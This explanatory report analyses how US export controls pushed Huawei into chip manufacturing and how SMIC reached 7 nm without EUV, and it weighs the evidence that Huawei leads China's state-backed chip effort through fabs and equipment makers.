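# Huawei's Role in China's Chip Manufacturing Under US Export Controls

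## How did export controls push Huawei into chip manufacturing?

Huawei is a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, smartphones and computers. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs chips, including the Ascend line of processors for artificial intelligence (AI). Until 2020, Huawei paid Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to manufacture its most advanced designs. The United States ended that arrangement through export controls, which are rules on who may buy American technology and on what terms. Huawei then turned to factories in China and to the Chinese companies that build machines for them. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an October 2023 paper by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes Huawei as the effective leader of a government-backed team. Whether that description is right and whether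 the controls have held China back are open questions. The answers depend on how companies divide the work of making a chip, and on what the US government blocked and when.

### Who does what in making a chip

Engineers at a chip design company first draw up a circuit using electronic design automation (EDA) software. A factory, or fab, then builds the circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines deposit a thin layer of material, print a pattern on it with light and etch away the unwanted parts, repeating this cycle fifty times or more. Other plants package and test the chips. *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* (Fuller, 2021) attributes American leverage over this chain to the software and equipment it uses. Three firms, two American and one a US-based division of Siemens, held about 73 percent of the world market for EDA software in 2018,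 and American companies had 52 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment.

Intel makes the chips it designs, while Apple, Qualcomm and Huawei pay foundries, which manufacture other companies' designs. TSMC is the leading foundry, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's most advanced. Foundries buy their machines from equipment makers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Generations of manufacturing technology are called nodes, and smaller numbers mean more advanced ones. In late 2018 Apple and Huawei were the only companies selling phones with processors at the 7-nanometre (nm) node. Huawei matched the world's best chip designers but, like Apple, relied on TSMC to make these processors because it had no means of making them itself.

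Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, are the hardest machines in a fab to replace. American equipment makers told Fuller in 2019 that Japanese firms competed with them, or could, in nearly every type of machine that Americans dominated. In lithography, only ASML and two Japanese companies, Canon and Nikon, operate at any competitive scale, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines.

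Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so it can print much finer lines in one pass than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which uses 193 nm light at its most advanced. A fab can still make fine features with DUV by exposing the same layer several times with offset patterns, but each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error. TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips with DUV alone by 2018 and later adopted EUV for its speed and reliability. When Allen wrote in 2023, no major chipmaker had mass-produced 5 nm chips without EUV. China has never received an EUV machine. ASML sold one to SMIC, but the Dutch government, at the request of the first Trump administration, held up delivery without granting or refusing permission. China's own lithography company, SMEE, had nothing close to mass production when Fuller assessed it in 2021.

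### Chinese chip policy before 2019

China's government had wanted a domestic chip industry for years before the United States restricted Huawei. In 2014 it set up a state investment fund for semiconductors, the "Big Fund", and in 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. According to Fuller, the spending favoured chip designers and fabs. Makers of equipment and materials got 4.2 percent of the Big Fund's first round, spread over 14 companies, and buyers in China got only 5 to 10 percent of their chip equipment from Chinese firms in 2018. Fabs had good reason to buy abroad because they rely on an equipment maker's experience to raise their yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Analysts cited by Fuller estimated that a fab would switch to a Chinese machine only if it expected a yield gain of at least 10 percent.

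Allen and Fuller date the change in this policy differently. Allen puts it in 2018. In April of that year, the US government cut off ZTE, Huawei's smaller Chinese rival, from American chips because ZTE had broken a settlement over its sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE came close to collapse before President Trump, who wanted a trade deal, let it settle again. After that, Allen argues, Chinese leaders treated self-sufficiency in chips as a matter of national security as well as industrial policy. Fuller finds no new push in 2018. Larger sums for equipment and EDA software came only with the Big Fund's second round in July 2019, two months after the United States acted against Huawei. Spending is probably the better guide, and it points to 2019, but a fund of that size takes time to raise, so the decision may have been made earlier.

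### The controls on Huawei, 2019 and 2020

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, including HiSilicon, on the Entity List. Sellers need a licence to supply controlled goods to listed organisations, and applications to supply Huawei would face a presumption of refusal. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites an indictment that accused Huawei of breaching US sanctions on Iran. Fuller sees a wider motive in the fear that American forces abroad would have to rely on 5G networks open to interference by the Chinese state.

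The listing blocked less than its backers expected. It applied to goods made in the United States and to foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content. Chips that Qualcomm designed in the United States and TSMC made in Taiwan could fall outside it, so Huawei could keep buying them, and TSMC could keep making HiSilicon's chips. Huawei's immediate losses were mostly in software. It lost Google's app store, which mattered a great deal for phone sales outside China, and the right to renew its EDA licences. Fuller, drawing on an interview from December 2019, writes that the officials behind the policy had learned the wrong lesson from ZTE. ZTE could barely design chips and needed American ones to survive, whereas Huawei could design its own through HiSilicon. Unnamed industry sources later told Allen that American suppliers were losing Huawei's business mainly because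 Huawei was replacing their chips with its own designs.

In May 2020 the bureau revised the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The new version required a licence for a foreign-made chip if Huawei had designed it and the plant relied on essential equipment, including testing machines, derived from American technology (Federal Register, 2020). No foundry capable of 7 nm production could do without such equipment, so the rule ended TSMC's production for HiSilicon, including the Ascend chips it had been making since 2019. But chips already in production could ship until 14 September, and Huawei used the time to stockpile chips. It could also still buy chips designed by other companies.

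The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that second route on 17 August 2020. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the licence requirement to chips from plants using American technology "no matter from whose design", whenever Huawei was the buyer, the user or any other party to the deal. It also added 38 affiliates to the list and ended a temporary licence that had let suppliers keep existing Huawei networks and phones running. Officials would still consider applications case by case for items useful only below the 5G level, so Huawei could go on selling phones but for a time had almost no 5G ones.

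### The damage, and the need for factories

Huawei's chip stockpiles delayed the effect of the controls. Fuller estimated that its stocks of certain chips would last up to eighteen months from September 2020, while Allen describes a two-year supply. Allen reports that Huawei's worldwide revenue fell 28.5 percent from 2020 to 2021. The company had sold 240 million phones in 2019, and early in 2023 it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million that year. To save chips for network equipment and its most expensive phones, Huawei sold its line of Intel-based servers and Honor, which had been a large part of its phone business. Some of the fall in phone sales reflects the fact that Honor's phones no longer counted as Huawei's, but Huawei would probably not have sold Honor if it had been able to get chips.

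HiSilicon's engineers were as skilled as before, but Huawei had no one to manufacture their chips. It could try to place orders through shell companies and hope that no foundry traced them. A lasting solution required a fab with no American equipment, and no advanced fab of that kind existed. Insiders in the American industry told Fuller they had estimated that building one would take four to six years, using ASML's lithography and machines that US firms produce entirely overseas. Fuller argued that a separate supply chain for one declining customer made no commercial sense for TSMC or an American toolmaker. The Chinese government had non-commercial reasons to pay for one.

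Huawei also couldn't simply move its orders to a Chinese foundry. In early 2021, SMIC's best process in mass production was 14 nm, and Fuller expected that line to reach 15,000 wafers a month only later that year. TSMC could already process 120,000 a month at 7 nm and 50,000 at 5 nm. To supply a customer of Huawei's size, China had to build new capacity and improve its technology, and Huawei had the money and motive to take part. With government support, it began planning a fab in Shanghai that the state-owned Shanghai IC R&D Center would run. The fab was meant to make 28 nm chips by the end of 2021 and 20 nm chips a year later. Mark Li, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, thought 28 nm chips would be good enough for 5G base stations. Fuller was doubtful about the plan, noting that it was vague about how much foreign equipment the fab would contain. He also cited an estimate that a fab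 with only Chinese machines could not make even 90 nm chips, a far older generation, before 2026.

### From Huawei to its suppliers

The US government had begun to restrict Chinese foundries too. It put SMIC on the Entity List on 18 December 2020, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cites evidence of dealings between SMIC and China's military industry. The terms were milder than Huawei's. Officials would presume refusal only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV machines, and would judge everything else case by case. That wording meant SMIC could still get most of the equipment for 7 nm production. Because SMIC uses American machines, the August 2020 rule barred it, like TSMC, from supplying Huawei without a licence. SMIC nevertheless made the 7 nm processor in the Mate 60 Pro, and Huawei returned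 to 5G with that phone in August 2023.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended its chip export controls from named companies to all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) contains two sets of measures. The first requires a licence to sell advanced computing chips, or computers that contain them, to anyone in China. The second covers chipmaking. It restricts certain machines outright, as well as any controlled item that the seller knows will go to a fab producing advanced chips. The Bureau's press release of the same day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gives the thresholds for these fabs: processors and other logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm and below, and flash storage with 128 layers or more. Americans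 could no longer help such fabs without a licence, and Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking equipment lost access to American parts.

These two sets of measures have opposite effects on Huawei. By one estimate that Allen quotes, the American company Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022. A ban on Nvidia's best processors hurts Chinese companies that want to train AI models, but it also removes the strongest competitor to Ascend. A ban on equipment limits the number and quality of Ascend chips a Chinese fab can produce.

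Controls on chips are also harder to enforce than controls on chipmaking machines. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell note in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025) that manufacturers make chips by the million and smugglers can hide them easily. Chipmaking machines are heavy, few in number, and difficult to install and maintain. The difference is smaller for spare parts. Some of Allen's industry sources described third parties diverting parts to prohibited Chinese fabs, but dismissed rumours that whole machines were diverted too.

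One weakness of the equipment controls is that the United States does not make all the equipment. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* (2022) reports that Washington acted in October 2022 without any commitment from its allies, and that US officials expected the controls to become less effective if other countries did not join. Japan's restrictions took effect in late July 2023. The Dutch restrictions followed in September, but gave companies until 1 January 2024 to complete deliveries that already had a licence. In lithography, they covered EUV and only the most advanced DUV machines. Chinese buyers used the delay to buy more equipment. A *Financial Times* analysis of customs data, cited by Allen, put China's imports of chipmaking equipment at $5.0 billion in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Neither ally had an equivalent of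 the Foreign Direct Product Rule, so a Japanese or Dutch company might still be able to supply China through a subsidiary in another country.

The United States tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in separate rules on 17 October 2023. Nvidia had been selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with the same processing power but slower links between chips, which kept them under the 2022 limits. According to *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*, a notice from the National Association of Manufacturers, the new chip rule based its limits only on computing power, so slower links no longer exempted a chip.

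The US export controls of 2 December 2024 dealt mainly with manufacturing. The law firm Thompson Hine counts new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, two more foreign direct product rules, and 140 additions to the Entity List. The package also restricted a component, high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of DRAM that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. This restriction affects Huawei directly as a maker of AI chips, because South Korean and American companies have long held a near monopoly on DRAM. Huawei's Ascend processors need this memory even when a Chinese fab makes them, so the company had to find a Chinese supplier, draw on stocks or get round the ban.

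## What did Allen's 2023 report argue?

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. Neither Huawei nor SMIC published specifications for the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000s. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to analyse them, found circuit features finer than in SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than in 5 nm chips. It concluded that SMIC had made the chip on N+2, its second-generation 7 nm process. HiSilicon designed the chip and put the 5G modem on the same piece of silicon as the main processor. Apple did not expect to combine the two for another three years.

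Much of Allen's CSIS paper is about how SMIC could make such a chip despite controls that US officials had written to prevent it. The October 2022 rules were even meant to push Chinese fabs back to technology older than 14 nm. Allen regards the chip as real progress that narrowed China's gap with the leading manufacturers but did not close it.

### How SMIC reached 7 nm

SMIC could take the DUV route that TSMC had used, so it did not need EUV. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Bloomberg columnist Tim Culpan that this meant repeating the lithography step four times or more. By July 2022, and possibly a year earlier, SMIC was already using this route to sell 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining, which are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense blocks of memory. Allen argues that in 2021 SMIC probably had the machines for a phone chip and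 lacked only the skill to run them reliably at scale. SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, so much of the development came before the October 2022 controls.

Many of the machines could come from SMIC's 14 nm line, which was in commercial production in 2019. Industry sources told Allen that sometimes more than 90 percent of the equipment can be reused between the two nodes. This made SMIC's Entity List terms very weak. Hardly anything except EUV lithography was "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below, so the presumption of refusal rarely applied. An exporter could truthfully tell the Commerce Department that its etching machine also made 14 nm chips, and officials, following the text of the rule, often approved the sale. Some suppliers did not need a license, because the rule covered only goods of US origin and American firms also built equipment in Singapore and Malaysia.

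As evidence of these approvals, Allen cites licensing records that a congressional committee released in October 2021. They cover 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). In those five months the Bureau of Industry and Security approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, about 90 percent of the applications it received. The licences were worth nearly $42 billion.

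That total almost certainly overstates what SMIC got. The Commerce Department told Reuters (in a story carried by the Deccan Herald) that exporters use only around half of all licences. The value on a licence is also an estimate of sales over its whole term, generally four years, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024). Reuters found that 121 of the 188 licences were for non-sensitive goods, which needed a licence only because SMIC was on the list. Those goods may still have included chipmaking machines, since some types needed no licence for most Chinese buyers until October 2022. Allen's sources told him that after August 2021 officials typically refused applications for SMIC's most advanced plants. The records support Allen's point that the rule was loose in its first months, but they do not show how much equipment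 reached the 7 nm line.

SMIC bought equipment heavily before and after its listing, and Allen thinks it may have stockpiled spare parts too. Equipment companies called such orders "non-market demand" because the buyers had strategic reasons unrelated to profit. War on the Rocks recounts that the United States reached a deal with Japan and the Netherlands in late January 2023. But until the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect months later, SMIC could buy most of what it needed from those two countries, South Korea and Taiwan.

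SMIC already had a working 7 nm line when the October 2022 controls took effect, so they could stop it only by cutting off parts and maintenance. In a December 2023 interview with The Wire China, Allen said that the Mate 60 Pro challenged the assumption that this would force SMIC to shut the line or sharply reduce its output. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, still expected that to happen. Allen thought it could, but only if more countries joined in, above all South Korea, which had become an important source of parts. The phone came out less than eleven months after the October rules, which is a short time to judge their effect if SMIC had parts in stock.

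### What Allen could not confirm

The text of the rules, the licence totals and the customs figures are public, but Allen relies on unnamed industry sources for what happened inside Chinese fabs. They told him that SMIC had received significant foreign technical advice, though only from non-Americans after October 2022, and that South Korean firms were servicing American machines. They also thought that Huawei had most likely designed the chip with pirated American software. That last claim has some independent support, because Huawei did not announce its own 14 nm design tools until March 2023, too late for a 7 nm phone chip that went on sale in August.

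Allen does not say who employs these sources, which makes it harder to judge how reliable their accounts are. Someone at an American equipment maker, for example, would have a commercial reason to complain about Korean competitors.

Allen is more guarded about diversion, meaning the use of equipment at a plant or for a purpose that the seller's licence does not allow. SemiAnalysis' *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, published in September 2023, asserts that SMIC bought machines for 28 nm production, lied to the sellers and used them at 7 nm. Allen quotes the passage but points out that the article gives no source for it and that its authors elsewhere cited "rumors from China". Some of his own sources dismissed stories of whole machines being diverted, but one called the diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant", and several believed that SMIC bought through shell companies that the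 Commerce Department had failed to identify. Allen argues that nobody had proved or disproved any of this and that the US government should investigate at once.

Allen was more confident that SMIC had broken a different rule, the one against supplying Huawei. Making the chip seemed to be enough to violate it, regardless of how or when SMIC had bought its machines.

### Capacity, yield and cost

A few thousand chips would have been a demonstration, whereas tens of millions would put Huawei back in the phone business. SMIC's most advanced fabs are on one site in Shanghai: SN1, which makes 14 nm chips, and SN2, which makes 7 nm chips. A Chinese investment firm reported in 2020 that SMIC planned to process 35,000 wafers a month at SN2. From that target Allen calculates a ceiling, assuming 550 chips on each wafer and no defects:

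35,000 wafers × 12 months × 550 chips = 231 million chips a year

The figure of 550 chips per wafer is reasonable. TechInsights measured the chip at 107 square millimetres. A standard 300 mm wafer has the area of about 660 such chips, but some are lost at the edge.

Allen's sources put SMIC's yield at roughly 50 percent, compared with 76 percent for TSMC's early 7 nm production in 2017. That halves the ceiling to about 115 million chips. SMIC was also well short of its target. One source told Allen that SN1 and SN2 together could process 35,000 wafers a month and that about a third of this capacity was making 7 nm chips, which lowers the figure to about 38 million.

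Huawei expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024, according to analysts with ties to its suppliers, and most or all of them would need the new kind of processor. At 50 percent yield, making those processors would take about 18,000 wafers a month, compared with fewer than 12,000 in 2023. The plan therefore depended on SMIC adding capacity or improving its yield. Allen's sources thought the two fabs would probably reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, in which case Huawei's phones would need a little over a third of that capacity.

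SemiAnalysis estimated a broadly similar capacity by counting lithography machines. It had heard that SMIC's first 7 nm fab would have 15 of the necessary DUV machines by mid-2024. It assumed that each would expose 165 layers an hour, half the speed ASML advertises, and that every wafer would need 60 layers. Fifteen machines running day and night at that rate could process nearly 30,000 wafers a month.

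The yield is much less certain. SemiAnalysis's contacts in China reported about 0.14 defects, presumably per square centimetre. If defects are randomly distributed, about 86 percent of chips this size would have none (e^(−0.14 × 1.07)). The true yield would be lower, since a chip with no defects can still be too slow or use too much power. But according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, a 2024 *Financial Times* report put SMIC's 7 nm yield at less than a third of TSMC's, which would be below 33 percent even if TSMC's were perfect. All three figures come from unnamed sources.

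| Yield | Basis | Chips a year if SMIC used 35,000 wafers a month for 7 nm | Chips a year if it used a third of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 percent | Defect rate from SemiAnalysis | 199 million | 66 million |
| 50 percent | Industry sources of CSIS | 115 million | 38 million |
| Below 33 percent | *Financial Times*, via Tom's Hardware | Under 77 million | Under 26 million |

Only the most optimistic yield would have covered 60 million phones with the 7 nm capacity that Allen's source described.

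Low yield raises the cost of each working chip, because a fab spends the same on a wafer whether its chips work or not. Allen assumed that Huawei paid SMIC $10,000 a wafer, about what Apple had paid TSMC at 7 nm. At that price, all 35,000 wafers a month would cost $4.2 billion a year, which he presents as a subsidy large enough to pay for SMIC's entire 7 nm output. Any money Huawei made on its phones would reduce the subsidy it needed. However, people connected to Chinese chip designers told the *Financial Times* that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC, which would raise the total to around $6 billion. The Chinese government could probably afford either amount. Reuters reported in September 2023 that the government was preparing a new $40 billion chip fund.

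### Allen's verdict and remedies

Allen concluded that since 2018 the United States had threatened China enough to make it stockpile and replace American technology, but had acted too loosely and too late to stop it from succeeding. He told The Wire China that the United States could sensibly have sold China nearly everything and used the profits to stay ahead, or sold it almost nothing and denied it the tools to replace American suppliers. Instead it signalled the second policy while much of the equipment still reached China, which he called "the worst of all possible worlds". He aimed this criticism especially at the first Trump administration.

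Allen's main example is Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash storage. By 2019, more than three years before the United States put it on the Entity List in December 2022, YMTC had 800 people working full time on removing American suppliers. The listing was far stricter than SMIC's, and YMTC had to drop plans for a more advanced product, at least for a time. By the time Allen wrote, newspapers reported that YMTC believed it could restart advanced production with subsidies, American machines it already owned, Dutch and Japanese equipment, and better Chinese tools.

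In Allen's view, the controls had apparently kept China from making chips more advanced than 7 nm at a competitive cost, and from making any chips more advanced than 5 nm. But they had failed by the standard US officials set, which was to halt and then reverse SMIC's progress.

In *Who's afraid of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro?*, a September 2023 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith disputes the idea that controls mainly speed up Chinese innovation. He doubts that Chinese firms would return to American suppliers if the controls ended, and asks why Beijing kept lobbying against them if they helped China. He recommends continually tightening the rules as China finds ways around them. Allen's account suggests a problem with this, because each round of tightening alerted Chinese buyers that more could follow and gave them time to stock up. But Smith is probably right that lifting the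 controls would not undo the effort they had encouraged.

Allen thought the only clear way to shut down SMIC's advanced fabs was for the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to ban several categories of exports to all of China, especially raw materials, simultaneously and without warning. He thought the case for these bans would be stronger if SMIC had lied to obtain its equipment, but he expected allies to resist if it had bought everything legally.

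Allen's firm recommendations were more modest. He wanted South Korea, Germany and ideally the whole European Union to join the controls, and he wanted allied governments to gain legal powers over know-how and their companies' foreign subsidiaries. He cited Japan's 2019 restrictions on selling chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which suppliers legally avoided by moving some production to Korean subsidiaries and joint ventures. He also called for an end to American and allied help for Chinese equipment makers, and for action against third parties that sell spare parts.

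The rest of Allen's argument concerns information and enforcement. A week after the launch, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, declined to comment on the chip until he knew more about it, though Chinese executives had been publicly discussing Huawei's return to 5G since July. Allen wanted better intelligence on the Chinese industry, partly because allies would ask for evidence before agreeing to stricter controls. Congress was about to cut the budget of the Commerce Department's export control bureau in real terms.

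### Thompson and Culpan

Near the end of the paper, Allen quotes two writers who took a calmer view of the phone. One of them, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that working at 7 nm on foreign machines might slow China down because it would delay learning to make chips entirely with Chinese equipment, starting from much older nodes and working forward. This argument depends on China having to choose between the two. Allen's evidence suggests that it was attempting both, since Chinese equipment makers were growing quickly while SMIC kept buying foreign machines.

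In Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law*, published on 18 October 2023, Thompson agrees with Allen that the equipment for 10 nm was also good enough for 7 nm. He concludes that the 10 nm line was arbitrary and that crossing it did not prove the controls had failed. He thinks 5 nm is the line that matters, because EUV becomes important there, and he expects the benefit of withholding EUV to show in 2030 and beyond.

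Thompson also thought SMIC was almost certainly not making the chip economically. But according to his own figures, TSMC charged less per transistor for its original 7 nm process, which used only DUV, than for 10 nm. So if SMIC was losing money, low yield is a better explanation than the lack of EUV.

Allen quotes Culpan's remark that US curbs "are porous, not useless". In a column of 4 September 2023, republished by TechCentral, Culpan argued that the rules were flawed because officials restricted equipment according to the chip it would produce. He compared this to banning jet engines above a certain speed when an aircraft maker can fit four slower ones. He thought SMIC might get to 5 nm with its existing tools but was very unlikely to go further.

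More than two years later, SMIC had still not reached 5 nm. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports that SMIC made the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max with a new process, a refinement of its 7 nm technology that comes close to a true 5 nm equivalent without EUV. This fits Thompson's and Culpan's expectations so far, but it also shows that SMIC kept improving after the controls tightened.

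### Huawei's part in the paper

Allen writes little about what Huawei directs, though his paper's title describes Huawei as having the steering wheel. In the introduction, he calls Huawei "effectively the leader of the Chinese government-backed team", with privileged influence over chip policy, based on a reported government initiative of March 2023. Much later, he mentions that Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Chinese maker of etching machines, belongs to a collaboration that Huawei leads. The surrounding passage is about AMEC's own progress and does not show Huawei directing its work. AMEC had told investors that 14 of the 35 etching tools it was developing for memory production were already in mass production, and a source told Allen that the others were at least two to five years away.

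Allen repeated the claim to The Wire China while explaining why he believed the government had backed the timing of the launch. He called Huawei "the head of a Chinese public-private team" but did not describe how the team worked.

The paper's fullest passage lists ten kinds of project that Huawei and its partners had under way, from chip design software, chipmaking equipment and fabs to AI models, operating systems and cloud computing. The list shows how much Huawei was trying to replace. But Allen does not name the partners on each project or separate the projects Huawei controlled from those it only took part in.

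## Does Huawei really lead China's chip effort?

Allen's claim that Huawei leads a national team could mean that Huawei gets better state support than other chip companies, controls the fabs, coordinates the companies that make chipmaking equipment, or has authority over policy. The evidence is strongest that Huawei coordinates equipment makers, at least in lithography. It is weakest for authority over policy, which belongs to the Communist Party.

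Few people who know the answer speak on the record, and Huawei usually ignores reporters' questions or denies the links they ask about. In *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin points out that the US Entity List gives Chinese companies a reason to hide their achievements.

### State support

In March 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese government would work more closely with a few successful chip companies. China Economic Review's *China increases some chipmaker powers*, a summary of that story, names the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, the equipment makers Naura and AMEC, and Huawei. The five would get easier access to subsidies and more control over state-backed research. According to Tech Monitor, they would no longer have to meet the strict performance targets that came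 with earlier grants. A Chinese industry insider told the *Financial Times* that the government would pay them to make and install Chinese tools "without any funding cap".

Neither account ranks Huawei above the other four. Allen's CSIS paper mentions the same initiative but omits Hua Hong. The idea that Huawei leads the group is his interpretation, which no public decree confirms. But Huawei was the only one of the five that did not openly run fabs or build machines for them, so officials probably already wanted it to do more than design chips.

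Hmaidi calls Huawei the "team lead" and repeats a report by Bloomberg and others that top officials in Beijing directly ordered it to lead in chip manufacturing. She also writes that Huawei has reportedly received 215 billion yuan ($30 billion) from the central and Shenzhen governments since 2021 to build fabs or help other companies build them. She takes both claims from news reports, so her brief doesn't independently confirm them. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* attributes the $30 billion estimate to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which lobbies for American chip companies. SMIC received only 1.95 billion yuan in subsidies in 2022, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the Huawei estimate covers several years and includes money for other firms.

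Support from Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, is easier to trace. An investment group backed by the city government has put money into three chip manufacturers, a chip developer and a supplier of materials and machinery. Hmaidi, again relying on Bloomberg, says they are all helping Huawei build a self-sufficient chip network. Huawei very probably has privileged support, but much of it seems to go to companies in its network, and no public figures show whether Huawei gets more than SMIC.

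### Control of fabs

In August 2023, Bloomberg reported on an SIA presentation about a network of fabs that Huawei was allegedly building under other companies' names. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* describes the five companies involved, whose links to Huawei differ considerably. The table lists the allegations alongside the reasons the US government later gave for restricting these companies.

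| Company | Products | Alleged link to Huawei, 2023 | Official US reason for restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua | Memory | Huawei acquired a plant from it | Advanced chip production (existing listing tightened in December 2024); no mention of Huawei |
| SiEn | Microcontrollers and power chips | Huawei acquired a plant from it | Risk of contributing to Huawei's efforts (December 2024) |
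| PXW | Image sensors and radio chips | Huawei was helping to build its fab | Risk of diverting goods to an unnamed company on the Entity List (December 2022) |
| Pensun | Logic chips at 28 and 40 nm | Huawei was helping to build its fab | Possibly the company listed as Pengxinxu, for the same reason as SiEn (December 2024) |
| SwaySure | Memory | State-backed company that would supply Huawei | Same reason as SiEn (December 2024) |

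None of these fabs could make advanced processors in 2023. The SIA's members compete with Chinese chipmakers, and Tom's Hardware cites no ownership records for any of the links.

The US government has supported part of the story. In December 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* named Huawei as one of the companies to which the memory maker YMTC might divert American goods. It did not name the company to which PXW might divert them. Unnamed sources told the trade publication DIGITIMES that PXW, like YMTC, was listed for being in Huawei's supply chain. That is plausible, but a company can pass goods to Huawei without being under its control.

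The official wording two years later was stronger. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) groups ten companies, including SiEn, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, because they pose a "significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to help China make advanced chips at home. Those three also came under one of that month's new foreign direct product rules. TechRadar infers that American investigators had concluded that the companies "function as one network", but the officials did not write that or describe Huawei as an owner, and they needed only to find a risk. Still, US agencies have intelligence that reporters lack, so their decision to group the ten companies around Huawei is some evidence of its role. The same notice lists 106 other entities, including Naura, for aiding the production of chips for military use, and does not mention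 Huawei in their case.

The state formally owns some of these fabs. Chinese state media, cited by EqualOcean, reported that SwaySure was founded in March 2022 with 5 billion yuan and that Shenzhen's state-owned assets controlled all of it. Huawei could still run these fabs in practice, and the best evidence on that comes from people in the industry.

Nikkei Asia's December 2024 investigation, *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*, describes Huawei task forces working inside other companies. According to several industry managers, Huawei hired hundreds of engineers with experience at TSMC, Intel, Applied Materials and KLA and sent them to its production partners, where they sit in on technical meetings and advise on production problems. Huawei sent one team to SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company in Jiangyin, to improve the packaging of its AI processors. SJ can now offer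 an alternative to TSMC's packaging technology, with about a tenth of the capacity. Huawei also sent a task force to SiEn, which built two more plants and began test production at 14 nm. In the SIA's account, SiEn's most advanced process had been 28 nm.

Nikkei Asia's sources are anonymous, and Huawei, SJ, SiEn and SwaySure did not comment. But the sources describe the work of specific teams, which makes their accounts more useful than a list of alleged affiliates. One executive who saw the "shadow of Huawei" across the industry added, "I don't want to exaggerate things". The sources describe technical guidance from an important customer, which gives Huawei influence over a fab but does not establish that Huawei decides what the fab builds or sells.

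Later claims about Huawei's fabs are bolder, and most are less well supported. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* compared satellite images from 2022 and 2025 and reported that Huawei was building three advanced fabs in the Guanlan area of Shenzhen, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. Satellite images are good evidence that someone is building fabs, but they can't show who will control them. The claim that Huawei controls eleven fabs through seven companies comes from South Korean media citing industry sources, according to a separate DIGITIMES article.

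In 2026 reports spread that Huawei and SwaySure were setting up a large memory fab in Shenzhen. it-daily's *China’s Memory Manufacturing Push* gives a planned capacity of 140,000 wafers a month but notes that nobody has independently confirmed the project. An article excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* traces many of the technical details to a single account on X. TechRadar reports that Huawei denies the claims about memory fabs, while it-daily and Slashdot mention only its earlier denial that it runs a network of state-backed fabs. Huawei has an obvious reason to deny both, because an admission could bring more restrictions on its partners. Its denial of the memory fab claims still deserves some weight because the evidence for them is so thin.

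SMIC runs China's most important fabs for advanced chips. The Financial Times' *Huawei’s big comeback tests limits of US chip controls* (June 2026), based on more than a dozen interviews, describes Chinese AI chip companies as dependent on domestic producers "led by SMIC". It also reports that Huawei has dedicated manufacturing lines starting up in 2026, but does not make clear who owns them. Huawei is a major customer of SMIC, and nothing published so far shows that it controls SMIC.

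### Coordination of equipment makers

Fabs are reluctant to risk their yield on new Chinese machines, and the makers of these machines need lenses, lasers and other parts from suppliers that may not yet make them well enough. Someone has to pay the suppliers and persuade a fab to take the risk. In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026), Ana-Maria Stanciuc recounts a September 2026 *Financial Times* report that Huawei does both for lithography. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the newspaper that Huawei had "a project management role in China's DUV push". He thought the work, which involves thousands of suppliers and customers, needed a central organiser.

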